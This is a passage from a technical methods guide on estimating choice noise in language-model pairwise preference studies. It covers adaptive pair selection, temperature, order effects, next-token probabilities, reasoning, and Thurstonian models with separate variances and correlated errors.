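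They report that choosing pairs this way gives a more accurate fit than choosing the same number at random. In an optional last step, they fill in the remaining pairs with the fitted model's predictions, where these are confident, and fit the model again. A noise test should skip that step because the filled-in answers come from a model with independent errors, so they would make that model look right.

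### More coherent choices in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues ran the procedure on 18 open-weight models and 5 proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, made more lopsided choices, and the fitted utilities predicted those choices better. Their preferences also formed fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of random sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. Newer models have since replaced all 5 proprietary ones.

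The trend has continued in later models. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models, the most capable being GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had each model carry out the task it chose. When the models chose which of two questions to answer, cycles became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. Some of this correlation may arise because weaker models tend to favor an option because of its position in the pair. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60. For choices between work tasks, the correlation was only −0.25, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

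These results are weak evidence about pair noise. A model that answered every question at random would form cycles in a quarter of all sets of three, but a rate as low as 1 percent can occur even when similar options are hard to tell apart. Most sets of three drawn from a long list contain options that are far apart in value, and the choices between those are nearly certain. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) proves that if items are evenly spaced in value and choices follow a standard logistic model, the expected number of cycles grows in proportion to the number of items, while the number of possible cycles grows with its cube. Doubling the list therefore cuts the share of cycles to about a quarter of what it was, even though neighboring items are as hard to tell apart as before. In the invented block, single answers about $a$, $a'$ and $b$ would form a cycle 18 percent of the time.

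The measure of fit is similarly insensitive to noise. Mazeika and colleagues reduced each choice probability to a winner and a loser, then counted how often the fitted utilities predicted the winner. In a Thurstonian model, the option with the higher mean is the favorite regardless of noise, so tripling the noise of every cross-category pair would not change the predicted winners. More lopsided choices are also ambiguous, because they can come from larger utility gaps or from less noise.

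### Why adaptive selection distorts a noise test

Choosing pairs with close fitted utilities is a sensible way to rank 500 outcomes, because the answers to those pairs are the hardest to predict, but it measures noise poorly. Evenly matched pairs provide no information about noise, and the procedure tends to skip the fairly lopsided pairs that provide the most.

The procedure also corrects underestimated utility gaps more readily than overestimated ones. Suppose two options are truly 1 unit apart. If early answers put the gap at 0.2, the procedure compares the pair again, and the new answers push the estimate back up. If early answers put the gap at 2, the procedure compares other pairs instead, and the estimate may stay too large. Fitted gaps therefore tend to be overestimated. Since pair noise is the utility gap divided by the z-value, a gap estimated at twice its true size also doubles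 the estimated noise. The overestimation could be worse for cross-category or within-category pairs, depending on which the procedure compared less often, so it could create a dissimilarity effect or hide one.

Educational researchers have met this problem in comparative judgment, where judges grade essays by comparing them two at a time. *Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reports that the usual estimates of essay quality can be materially biased, especially with few comparisons. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, measured how much adaptive pairing inflates reliability, the share of the spread in scores that reflects real differences between essays. An adaptive study of English essays reported a reliability of 0.97, but the figure was 0.82 when judges compared every possible pair in a subset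 of the essays. A separate study without adaptive pairing reported only 0.70, yet its scores agreed slightly better with the examiner's marks.

In principle, adaptive selection does no harm in a large sample if the analyst uses every answer, including the early ones that guided the selection, and the fitted model is correct. But each option usually appears in few comparisons, and the analyst cannot assume that a model with independent errors is correct, because that is what the test is meant to find out.

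The simplest remedy is to fix the list of pairs before collecting any answers. With a small set of options, a researcher can ask about every pair, as Chawla and colleagues did with 50 items (1,225 pairs) per task. Ajayi and colleagues compared every version of every option with the same 30 reference statements. The four-option blocks described above are also a fixed design.

A random sample of pairs is unbiased too, but it wastes many questions on pairs where the choice is nearly certain. If the options' mean utilities have a standard deviation three times the pair noise, only about 37 percent of random pairs have a choice probability between 0.02 and 0.98. A more efficient method is to use a pilot to sort pairs into bins by category and approximate utility gap, then draw at random within each bin. Adaptive selection can still help in the pilot.

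### Three kinds of variability

A model's choices can vary in three ways, and each calls for its own design.

| Kind | What changes | Design that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling variability | Nothing in the prompt | Send one prompt many times at a temperature above 0 |
| Presentation variability | Order, wording or labels, but not the options | Send many versions of one question |
| Reversals between pairs | The options, in related pairs | Ask about connected pairs, such as chains or blocks |

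Sampling variability is closest to what Thurstone had in mind, but presentation variability is easy to mistake for it. Suppose a model picks $x$ 95 percent of the time under one wording and 45 percent under another. Its choice is almost certain under the first wording and nearly even under the second, but the pooled choice probability of 0.70 looks like one moderately noisy preference.

The chance that two answers disagree splits neatly into these two parts. If $p_v$ is the choice probability under version $v$ and $\bar p$ is the average over versions, then

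$$2\bar p(1-\bar p) = \text{average of } 2p_v(1-p_v) \;+\; 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_v).$$

In the example, sampling accounts for 0.295 of the 0.42 total, and the difference between wordings accounts for 0.125. A researcher can estimate the sampling part directly by counting how often two answers to the same version disagree. Either part could grow with dissimilarity, so it is best to calculate both for within-category and cross-category pairs.

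Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the way a question is presented affects the preferences of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, rephrased the question, relabeled the options and placed the question inside long software engineering logs. The fitted mean utilities correlated strongly across versions, which is reassuring about the ranking of outcomes. However, because the outcomes differ as much as a kayak and an asteroid impact, the correlation could be strong even if choices between closely matched options shifted a lot. It also doesn't involve the noise estimates.

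Reversals between pairs can occur even when choices within each pair never vary. A model might pick $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $w$ and $w$ over $x$ every time, under every wording. Repeating each question would show perfect consistency, and the cycle would appear only when all three pairs were compared. Chawla and colleagues looked for milder cases while holding the presentation constant, testing each of the eight combinations of four wordings and two orders separately. In all eight, every model violated strong stochastic transitivity on every task more than sampling error would allow if choices depended only on the gap between the options' scores. Pooling different wordings therefore can't be the whole explanation. The violations could still come from noise that differs between pairs, or from a model that evaluates an option differently depending on what it is compared with.

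### Temperature

Before drawing an answer, the software divides the log-odds between the possible answers by the temperature. If a model picks "A" with probability 0.70 at temperature 1, it picks "A" with probability 0.84 at temperature 0.5 and 0.99 at temperature 0.2. At temperature 0, it always picks the more likely answer.

For one-letter answers, lowering the temperature therefore acts much like reducing the noise in every pair by the same factor. The ratio of cross-category to within-category noise should barely change if all pairs use the same temperature. But the choice probabilities move closer to 0 or 1, which makes the ratio harder to estimate. Mazeika and colleagues found correlations above 0.99 between the mean utilities they fitted at different temperatures, but they report no such comparison for the noise.

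At a temperature of 0, a model's repeated answers to one prompt are nearly identical. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning about fables, treats them as identical. Ajayi and colleagues asked each question ten times in each order at a temperature of 0, which took about 420,000 calls per model. Ten nearly identical answers give about as much information as one, so each comparison has roughly two observations, one per order. The resulting choice probabilities are almost always 0, 0.5 or 1, which probably contributes to the extreme values they report.

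At a temperature of 0, researchers have to vary the prompt to estimate choice probabilities, and each prompt variant counts as one observation. With 50 wordings in two orders, the choice probability is the share of the 100 variants in which the model picks $x$. Its standard error depends on the number of variants, not on how many times each is repeated, and measures only the variability due to presentation.

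Even at higher temperatures, sampling may produce little variety. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B named only two different airports when asked 300 times to name one destination for a flight from Indianapolis. When asked once to write out a distribution, it listed 35 airports. A written distribution may be useful for simulating travelers, but it describes what the model expects people to choose rather than recording the model's own choices. For a noise test, it is better to run a pilot and look for pairs where repeated answers vary.

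### Order effects

When two options are close in value, a model's answer often depends on which one comes first. Mazeika and colleagues found that on such pairs GPT-4o tends to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B", whichever outcome has that letter. They argue that models express indifference this way when forced to choose. A person who doesn't care might also pick the first option each time. If a model answers "A" ten times in each order, averaging over both orders gives an even split. Models fitted to averaged data predicted held-out choices markedly better. The tendency seems to depend on the options, since GPT-4o always answered "A" for a car against $3,000 but did not when the sum was much larger or smaller.

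Critics replied that if swapping two letters can change the answer, the preference must be weak, and the question may be measuring a habit of answering. The preference is surely weak on closely matched pairs, but Mazeika and colleagues claim this too. It is harder to tell whether the habit expresses anything, and the evidence from averaging doesn't settle this. If a model simply had a fixed push toward "A", of the same size for every pair, the push would decide only the close choices, and averaging would still improve the fit by cancelling it.

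Next-token probabilities could distinguish the two explanations. A fixed push toward "A" should change the log-odds by the same amount in every pair, even those where the model's sampled answers are all the same. If the model instead answers "A" when it is indifferent, the change should appear mostly in closely matched pairs.

Averaging choice rates over the two presentation orders can make a pair look noisier than it is. Suppose the z-value for $x$ over $y$ would be 0.5 without any order effect, and the push toward the first position adds or subtracts 1. The model then picks $x$ 93 percent of the time when it comes first and 31 percent when it comes second. The average is 62 percent, which has a z-value of 0.31, so the pair seems to have about 1.6 times its actual noise. If a push of this size affects only the cross-category pairs, they will look noisier even if dissimilarity has no effect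 on noise.

The order effect may differ between cross-category and within-category pairs if the cross-category pairs have longer descriptions. Wang and colleagues found that position biases tended to be larger for work tasks, which have long descriptions, than for short questions. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B's bias on work tasks multiplied the odds of picking the first option by 257.

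Converting each order's choice proportion to a z-value before combining them solves this. In the example, the z-values 1.5 and −0.5 average to 0.5, the correct figure. In a block, the researcher can calculate $z(a,b) - z(a',b)$ separately for each order, which cancels the push, and then average the two differences. With few repetitions, it is better to fit a position term to the raw counts, as Wang and colleagues do, and to let it differ between within-category and cross-category pairs.

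If a model gives the same letter in every repetition in both orders, its choice never varies within an order, and the even split between the options comes entirely from averaging the two orders. Counting that pair as highly variable would confuse variability due to presentation order with sampling variability.

### Letters, probabilities and free text

Sampling a one-letter answer many times is simple and works with any model. If the model's developer reveals next-token probabilities, a single call gives the choice probability without sampling error. The researcher divides the probability of one letter by the sum of both letters' probabilities. If "A" has a probability of 0.60 and "B" has 0.20, the choice probability for the option labeled "A" is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

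Reading the next-token probability directly is most useful for lopsided pairs, where even hundreds of unanimous answers only put a lower bound on the z-value. A probability of 0.9995, for example, gives a z-value of 3.3. The result applies only to one prompt, so the researcher still has to vary the option order and wording.

Next-token probabilities aren't always available. *MORABLES* reports that OpenAI's interface gave them for GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens, while Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the reasoning models it tested offered nothing similar. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) points out that tokens outside the reported list get no value, and that the most likely first token may not match the answer the model would write, for example because the model would begin with "My answer is". Researchers can restrict the output to the permitted letters or supply the opening words themselves,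 but both change the question slightly.

*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found that first-token probabilities closely tracked the results of repeated sampling for survey questions with fixed options, but cautions that this may not hold for open-ended answers. Researchers running a noise test can make the same comparison by sampling about 100 answers for some of the pairs, including both within-category and cross-category pairs.

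Free text lets the model explain itself, hedge or refuse. Someone then has to turn each reply into a choice, and misreadings add noise. Chawla and colleagues note that models often refuse to choose in difficult ethical cases, or state that they are picking at random. They discard replies that name neither option. If a model refuses more often when choosing between money and lives, the discarded replies will come mostly from cross-category pairs, and the remaining choices may be unusually decisive. A forced-choice format avoids most refusals, but records a firm answer where the model might have declined. Collecting some pairs in both formats would show whether the noise ratio depends on the format.

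### Reasoning on and off

Reasoning models write a long intermediate text before they answer, and most of the variability in their choices arises there. Once a model has written "so I prefer the week of health", the final letter is close to certain. A researcher therefore has to repeat the whole run, including the reasoning, because the probability of the final letter after a single run would make choices look far more consistent than they are.

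The reasoning text may also show where the noise comes from. For example, a model could put a dollar value on a week of health and use it to compare the options. If that value differs between runs, the noise comes from the rate at which the model trades money against health, and comparisons between two sums of money would be unaffected. Checking the runs for such figures is easy, though the written reasoning may not reflect everything that influenced the answer.

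Reasoning may also shift the utility gaps. Mazeika and colleagues had inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In a comment quoted in the forum discussion *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, Mazeika wrote that adding reasoning brings such exchange rates much closer to one.

Order effects also appear to be smaller with reasoning. In Wang and colleagues' data, a position bias of average size would lead a model without reasoning to pick its favored position 79 percent of the time between two equally good questions, and 92 percent between two equally good work tasks. For models that reason, the figures are 63 and 64 percent. The groups contain different models, however, so some of the difference may have other causes. Running one model on identical pairs with reasoning switched on and off would be a better test. The researcher should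 analyze the two sets of answers separately, because pooling them would add variability that neither setting has on its own.

### What to record

Averages can't be taken apart later, so it's best to save every answer separately, along with:

- The exact model version, the provider and the date. Chawla and colleagues used open-weight models partly because companies can change hosted models and default settings without notice.
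- The temperature, the other sampling settings, the system prompt, and whether reasoning was on and how many tokens it could use.
- The full prompt, including the wording, the order of the options and the label of each one.
- The raw reply, including refusals and unreadable replies, and the reasoning text if there is any.
- Next-token probabilities for both labels, where available, and the probability left over for other tokens.
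- Each option's category and length, and the pair's dissimilarity score, fixed before the first answer.
- How the pair got onto the list (planned, random or adaptive), and whether the answer belongs to the pilot or to the final data.

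## Giving each option its own variance

Some options may be noisy against every rival, as Busemeyer's high-variance gamble was. Before attributing extra noise to how dissimilar two options are, a researcher should therefore fit the own-variance model to find out how much of that noise single options can explain.

### Fitting the model to the counts

Suppose the language model picked $x$ over $y$ in $k_{xy}$ of $n_{xy}$ repetitions. For any proposed means and standard deviations, the own-variance model gives a choice probability $p_{xy}$, which is $\Phi$ of the utility gap divided by $\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}$. The log-likelihood of all the counts is

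$$\log L = \sum_{\text{pairs}} \left[\, k_{xy}\log p_{xy} + (n_{xy}-k_{xy})\log(1-p_{xy}) \,\right].$$

Fitting means searching for the values that make this sum as large as possible. Because the formula uses raw counts, unanimous pairs can stay in the data, and a pair with 500 answers counts for more than one with 20.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researcher has to fix both by convention. A sensible choice is to make the means average zero and the standard deviations have a geometric mean of 1. Setting one option's standard deviation to 1 fits the data equally well, but then every other estimate depends on how precisely the data determine that option's noise.

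With $n$ options, the model has $n$ means and $n$ standard deviations. These two conventions each remove one free parameter, leaving $2n-2$. The equal-noise model has $n-1$.

| Options | Equal-noise parameters | Own-variance parameters | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 9 | 18 | 45 |
| 144 | 143 | 286 | 10,296 |

Three options give too few pairs to determine the parameters, but ten give more than enough. The pairs must also connect all the options because, as Cattelan points out, researchers can combine two sets of comparisons only if the sets share at least one item. If a researcher compares money only with money and health only with health, a gap on one scale can't be compared with a gap on the other.

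Thurstone saw early on that unequal variances distort a scale. His *Equally Often Noticed Differences* describes three handwriting specimens, A, B and C, each with a standard deviation one and a half times that of the one before. People judge B better than A 71 percent of the time and C better than B 71 percent of the time, yet the gap between B and C is one and a half times the gap between A and B.

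Detecting this takes a lot of data. In the same example, the own-variance formula implies that C beats A 84.5 percent of the time, while adding z-values under equal noise gives 86.7 percent. Although the largest standard deviation is 2.25 times the smallest, the two predictions differ by only about two percentage points. With 1,000 repetitions the standard error is 1.1 points, so this one comparison would barely distinguish them.

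Thurstone's *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* shows how to estimate the separate dispersions and gives a criterion for choosing between Case III and Case V. *A Solution for Case III of the Law of Comparative Judgment* (Burros and Gibson, 1954) gives a method that doesn't require the dispersions to be nearly equal. Today a general-purpose optimizer can maximize the likelihood directly, but it can still go wrong.

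### Starting values and runaway estimates

The equal-noise log-likelihood has no false peaks, so a search that keeps climbing finds the best fit if one exists. With separate variances, false peaks are possible. It helps to fit the equal-noise model first and start the search for separate variances from its means, with every standard deviation at 1. Searching over the logarithms of the standard deviations keeps them positive. The researcher should repeat the search from several random starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. If different starting points give nearly the same likelihood but very different variances, the data do not determine the variances.

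Choice probabilities near 0 or 1 cause most of the estimation problems. Cattelan notes that an item that wins every comparison gets an infinite estimate, and describes likelihood penalties that keep the estimate finite. In the own-variance model, the standard deviations can also grow without bound.

An option's estimated standard deviation can drift to zero because a small value fits the data almost as well as zero does. If the option's rivals all have a standard deviation of 1, lowering its own from 1 to 0.1 reduces the pair noise from 1.41 to 1.005, and lowering it further to zero reduces the pair noise only to 1.

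An option's estimated variance can also grow without limit, along with its estimated mean. This happens when the option's choice probabilities hardly depend on its rival. For example, an option with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 100 has a z-value of about 1 against any ordinary rival, so it wins about 84 percent of the time whether the rival is good or bad.

A penalty that pulls the log standard deviations toward a common value prevents both kinds of drift. It should be weak enough to preserve real differences, and the researcher can choose its strength by checking how well the fitted model predicts held-out pairs.

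A single stray answer can also distort the variance estimates. Suppose a pair has a predicted probability of 0.99999, and the model picks the worse option once in 500 attempts. That one answer lowers the log-likelihood by 11.5. Raising the pair noise by about half would cut the loss to roughly 7, so the fit strongly favors larger variances, which then affect every other comparison with those options. Chawla and colleagues handle this with a parameter $\alpha$, the probability that an answer is a coin flip instead of following the preference model. In the example, setting $\alpha$ to 0.2 percent reduces the loss by about as much without changing the variances.

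The way unreadable answers are scored can also create variance. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which tests whether fitted utilities predict what a model will work for, gives half a vote to each option when a reply contains no valid choice. This is harmless if such replies are rare. But if a model picks an option in 95 percent of its valid replies and refuses 20 percent of the time, the recorded share falls to 86 percent and the apparent noise rises by half. If one option provokes refusals against every rival, those refusals will make its fitted variance large. Refusals are better recorded as a separate outcome.

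### What a large variance means

A large fitted variance makes an option's comparisons with all its rivals noisier. Suppose an option has a mean of 0 and three rivals have means of −2, 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the option's own standard deviation is also 1, it beats them 92, 50 and 8 percent of the time. If its standard deviation is 5, it beats them 65, 50 and 35 percent of the time. Every uneven comparison moves toward an even split, including those with options of the same kind.

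Vague wording can produce this pattern. "A stranger's life improves significantly" might mean a better apartment on one attempt and a cure for blindness on the next, so the option's value varies from attempt to attempt, whatever the alternative is. Mazeika and colleagues used the outcome "You receive a horse", which may have a similar problem because it isn't clear what receiving a horse would involve for a language model.

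A researcher can check whether the wording causes the noise by rewriting the option to specify the improvement and seeing whether the fitted variance drops. Noise can also come from the pairing of two options. For example, a precisely described week of health and a precise sum of money might each be easy to compare with options of their own kind, and the noise would appear only when the model has to weigh one against the other.

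The fitted variances also depend on the assumption of independent errors. Cattelan gives an example with three items. In one version, the errors are independent and each has a variance of 1. In the other, the variances are 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25, and some of the errors are correlated. The variance of the difference is 2 for every pair in both versions, so the choice probabilities are identical, and no amount of choice data could show whether the second item is twice as variable as the first.

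### Why no four variances fit the block

In the four-option block, the model picks $a$ over $a'$ and $b$ over $b'$ 90 percent of the time, but $a$ over $b$ and $a'$ over $b'$ only 70 percent of the time. Independent errors rule this out. Under independence, the squared noise of a pair is the sum of two variances, so

$$s(a,b)^2 + s(a',b')^2 = \sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+\sigma_{a'}^2+\sigma_{b'}^2 = s(a,a')^2 + s(b,b')^2.$$

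Both sides add up the same four variances, so the equality holds for any values they might take.

The choices contradict it. Since $a$ usually beats $a'$, $a'$ usually beats $b$, and $b$ usually beats $b'$, the four means must fall in the order $a > a' > b > b'$. The gap from $a$ to $b$ is therefore larger than the gap from $a$ to $a'$, but its z-value is smaller, 0.52 against 1.28. Noise is the gap divided by the z-value, so $s(a,b)$ must be larger than $s(a,a')$ by a factor of at least 2.4. In the same way, the gap from $a'$ to $b'$ is larger than the gap from $b$ to $b'$ but has a smaller z-value, so $s(a',b')$ is larger than $s(b,b')$. Each term on the left is larger than its counterpart on the right, and the left side is at least about six times the right, so the two sums cannot be equal.

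Comparing pairs that share an option shows the conflict more intuitively. The pairs $(a,b)$ and $(a,a')$ share $a$, so if $(a,b)$ is noisier, $b$ must have a larger variance than $a'$. The pairs $(a',b')$ and $(b,b')$ share $b'$, so if $(a',b')$ is noisier, $a'$ must have a larger variance than $b$, which contradicts the previous requirement.

This argument allows noise to differ between cross-category pairs. It does rely on $a'$ beating $b$ more than half the time, which is the least certain of the observations, since 55 percent in 500 repetitions is only a little over two standard errors from an even split. But the conclusion would still hold if $b$ were somewhat better than $a'$, as long as the difference was less than about half of each within-category gap.

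The own-variance model cannot produce every combination of six probabilities, even though it has six free parameters for the four options and the block has six pairs. A fitting routine can, for example, match the three pairs among $a$, $a'$ and $b$ exactly and let the variance of $b'$ grow without limit. The model then predicts that $a$, $a'$ and $b$ each beat $b'$ 81 percent of the time, but the observed figures are 82, 70 and 90 percent.

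With 500 answers per pair, the log-likelihood of this fit is about 33 below that of a perfect one. If the own-variance model were correct, fewer than 5 percent of samples would show a shortfall above about 6. The best equal-noise fit falls short by about 87. The own-variance model therefore fits much better than the equal-noise model here, even though no set of variances is right. A researcher who compared only these two models might wrongly conclude that each option has its own noise variance.

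If options in the same category have the same variance, the equality implies that the squared noise of a cross-category pair is the average of the squared noise of pairs within each category. Cross-category pairs can then be noisier than pairs in one category, but not both. If they are noisier than both, the noise depends on the pairing as well as on each option's own variance. Possible causes include dissimilarity and dominance within the categories.

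### Why each category needs two options

A researcher might use two sums of money and a single health option to ask fewer questions. In the block, that leaves the triple $a$, $a'$ and $b$, with choice probabilities of 0.90, 0.55 and 0.70. The own-variance model fits these exactly. If the two money options each have a standard deviation of 0.71, so that the noise between them is 1, the health option needs a standard deviation of 3.1. The week of health would then appear more than four times as noisy as either sum of money, and the data would give no evidence against this.

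Adding $b'$ makes this account testable. If $b'$ is as noisy as $b$, the two must be far apart in value for the model to pick $b$ 90 percent of the time. But then $b'$ must also be far below the money options, and the model should pick $a'$ over it 97 percent of the time, whereas the observed rate is 70 percent. A different variance for $b'$ would change this prediction, but by the proof above, no variance for $b'$ can fit all the observed choice rates.

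If the second category has only one option, noise from that option can therefore be mistaken for noise from the pairing, or the reverse. The same problem arises in a study with many sums of money and one rescue scenario, because the scenario's variance could account for the extra noise in every cross-category pair.

Separate variances can also explain violations of strong stochastic transitivity. They perfectly explain the triple, which violates it because $a$ beats $b$ less often than it beats $a'$. Chawla and colleagues tested seven language models, assuming that every item's noise comes from the same distribution. Their test therefore rejects the equal-noise model, but not a single ranking in which some jokes, cities or moral dilemmas are noisier than others. Their proposed mixture of several rankings may still be the better explanation, but they compared it only with single-ranking models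 that have no item-specific noise.

### Who uses which version

Mazeika and colleagues fit a separate variance for each of their 500 outcomes. They also trained linear probes, simple formulas applied to a model's internal activations, to predict each outcome's mean and variance. In larger models, these probes predicted choices almost as well as the directly fitted utilities did. But the probes took the model's representation of one outcome at a time as input, so they could only capture noise that belongs to individual options.

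Autenrieth uses the same model for the 144 teaching scenarios, which GPT-5.1 compared in every possible pair. The fitted utilities run from −9.65, for a scenario that portrays Western culture as superior, to +6.62, for one in which the AI automatically adapts to visual impairment. Autenrieth gives no variances, so a utility gap of 2 could mean a nearly certain choice or an almost even split.

The distribution of answers suggests that those variances would be hard to interpret anyway. GPT-5.1 gave the same answer all ten times in 74 percent of pairs, which is compatible with any true probability of that answer above about 0.74. Another 9.9 percent of pairs (1,018) split five to five, which is more than independent answers with a fixed probability could plausibly produce. Such answers should make counts of four or six at least 1.67 times as common as counts of five, which implies at least about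 1,700 pairs, but only about 1,170 pairs have counts of three, four, six or seven. The likely reason is an order effect. Each order appeared five times, so a model that always picks the same letter produces an exact tie. An own-variance model fitted to the pooled counts would account for these ties with a small gap or a large variance.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* uses a simpler model that fixes every standard deviation at 1. It collects 12,500 comparisons of 500 concepts, so each concept appears in about 50, which is little data for estimating a separate variance. The equal-noise model is also reasonable for the paper's purpose of measuring how training affects the overall consistency of preferences.

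Its main measure is the average distance of the fitted probabilities from an even split, on a scale from 0 to 100. For Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, this fell from 65.3 to 33.4 after training on synthetic documents in the usual way. With the noise fixed at 1, the drop appears as smaller utility gaps. Unchanged gaps would produce the same drop if the noise had at least roughly doubled for every option, and both explanations fit the choices equally well.

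### Comparing the versions on held-out pairs

The own-variance model contains the equal-noise model as a special case, so it always fits the same data at least as well. To test whether the extra parameters capture real differences in variance, the researcher should fit both models to some of the pairs and compare how well they predict the rest.

The researcher should hold out whole pairs, as Chawla and colleagues do when they split the pairs into five groups and predict each group from the other four. Holding out only some of the answers to each pair would mostly test whether the language model makes the same choices when a question is repeated. With ten options, each group contains 9 of the 45 pairs, which leaves 36 to estimate 18 parameters. A single four-option block is too small, because removing one pair leaves five pairs to estimate six parameters.

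The score should be the log-likelihood of the held-out answers. Many studies, including that of Mazeika and colleagues, use accuracy instead, which depends only on which fitted mean is higher. The fitted variances can affect accuracy only by changing the order of two fitted means, which happens mostly with closely matched options, where the majority answer is uncertain.

For example, adding z-values under equal noise predicts that $a$ beats $b$ 92 percent of the time, when the true figure is 70 percent. Both figures are above 50 percent, so the accuracy in predicting the more likely winner is perfect. But the log-likelihood is worse than under the true figure by 0.2 per answer, or about 100 over 500 answers.

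Autenrieth reports an accuracy of 92.79 percent, or 9,554 of the 10,296 pairs. The 742 errors are fewer than the 1,018 exact ties, which have no majority to predict, so at least 276 ties must have counted as correct. The score therefore depends on how ties were counted as well as on the quality of the fit. Most of the remaining pairs were unanimous, so any sensible ranking would get them right.

Accuracy is enough for checking a ranking. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* holds out 5 percent of pairs and requires an accuracy of at least 0.85 on them before using the utilities. All 28 combinations of model and topic passed. The later experiments only compare outcomes from the top third of a ranking with outcomes from the bottom third, so the variances and small errors in the order hardly matter.

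Chawla and colleagues score predicted probabilities by squared error, which depends on the noise. But squared error gives little weight to lopsided pairs, which contain most of the information about noise. Predicting 0.55 when the truth is 0.50 gives a squared error about 30 times larger than predicting 0.999 when the truth is 0.99. By log-likelihood, the second mistake is nearly three times as bad as the first. A few stray answers can dominate the log-likelihood, though, so both models should include the coin-flip parameter.

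Scoring within-category and cross-category pairs separately is also useful. If noise depends only on the individual options, the own-variance model should predict both kinds equally well. If it depends on the pair, the predicted choice probabilities will tend to be too far from 50% for cross-category pairs and too close to 50% for within-category pairs. An overall score could hide these opposite errors, especially if the own-variance model beats the equal-noise model on both kinds.

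## Allowing correlated errors

In the four-option block, choices between money and health are noisier than choices within either category. Giving each option its own variance cannot reproduce this pattern, but also allowing correlated errors can, because error that two options share cancels when the model compares them. The noise in a comparison then depends on how noisy each option is and how much error the two share.

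### Fitting the block by hand

The simplest version gives all four options the same variance $\sigma^2$, a correlation $r$ between options of the same category, and no correlation between money and health. The formula for pair noise then gives

$$s_A^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-r) \quad\text{within a category,} \qquad s_X^2 = 2\sigma^2 \quad\text{across categories,}$$

so the squared noise ratio is $1/(1-r)$. A noise ratio of 3.2 has a square of 10.24, which requires $r = 1 - 1/10.24 \approx 0.90$.

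This model has four free parameters, the three utility gaps and $r$, and reproduces all six choice probabilities almost exactly. With 500 answers per pair, its log-likelihood is within 0.1 of a perfect fit, whereas the own-variance model's is about 33 below a perfect fit despite its six parameters.

The value 0.90 depends on the assumption that errors on money and health are uncorrelated. If their correlation were 0.5, the within-category correlation would have to be 0.95, and if it were −0.5, 0.85. All three versions predict the same choices. One combination of covariances is the same in all of them:

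$$\mathrm{cov}(a,a') + \mathrm{cov}(b,b') - \mathrm{cov}(a,b) - \mathrm{cov}(a',b') = \tfrac12\left[s(a,b)^2 + s(a',b')^2 - s(a,a')^2 - s(b,b')^2\right].$$

This quantity is zero when errors are independent. In the block it is 9.24, in units where the within-category noise is 1. A positive value means that errors on options of the same kind move together more than errors on options of different kinds, as the dissimilarity hypothesis predicts.

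### Why pairwise choices do not determine the covariances

A researcher might prefer to drop the simplifying assumptions and estimate every variance and covariance. Pairwise choices do not contain enough information for that. With $n$ options there are $n$ means and $n(n+1)/2$ variances and covariances. Fixing the zero and the unit of the scale removes two parameters. Another $n$ drop out because no choice can reveal them, a result that Cattelan credits to the psychometrician Rung-Ching Tsai. Pick any number $d_x$ for each option and add $d_x + d_y$ to the covariance of $x$ and $y$, which adds $2d_x$ to the variance of $x$. The variance of the difference between $x$ and $y$ changes by $2d_x + 2d_y - 2(d_x + d_y) = 0$. That leaves

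$$\frac{n(n+3)}{2} - (n+2) = \frac{n(n-1)}{2} + (n-2)$$

parameters, or $n-2$ more than there are pairs. Four options have 8 parameters and 6 choice probabilities, and ten options have 53 and 45. Adding options makes the excess larger.

The block shows how much this matters. Keep the two within-category noises at 1, choose a utility gap between $a'$ and $b$, and divide each pair's gap by its z-value to get its noise. The hand fit put that gap at 0.40, but other values also work:

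| Pair | z-value | Noise if the gap is 0.35 | Noise if the gap is 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ over $a'$ | 1.28 | 1 | 1 |
| $b$ over $b'$ | 1.28 | 1 | 1 |
| $a'$ over $b$ | 0.13 | 2.79 | 3.58 |
| $a$ over $b$ | 0.52 | 3.11 | 3.30 |
| $a'$ over $b'$ | 0.52 | 3.11 | 3.30 |
| $a$ over $b'$ | 0.92 | 3.18 | 3.29 |

Each column comes from a valid covariance matrix and reproduces all six probabilities exactly. The second of the two surplus parameters lets the noise between $b$ and $b'$ differ somewhat from the noise between $a$ and $a'$. But no covariance matrix allows a gap of 0.2, because the noise between $a$ and $b$ would then exceed the sum of the noise from $a$ to $a'$ and from $a'$ to $b$. The earlier bound also holds in every possible fit, so $a$ is always at least 2.4 times as noisy against $b$ as against $a'$. The choices can therefore establish that the noise differs between pairs,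 although they cannot determine the covariance matrix.

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that this ambiguity is unavoidable. They adopt the conventions that the means sum to zero, each row of the covariance matrix sums to zero, the variances sum to $n$, and the matrix has rank $n-1$. For any $n \ge 3$ and any means and covariance matrix that meet these conventions, infinitely many other combinations of means and covariances give exactly the same choice probability for every pair. In the simplest case, all means are equal, and every pair splits 50-50 whatever the covariances are.

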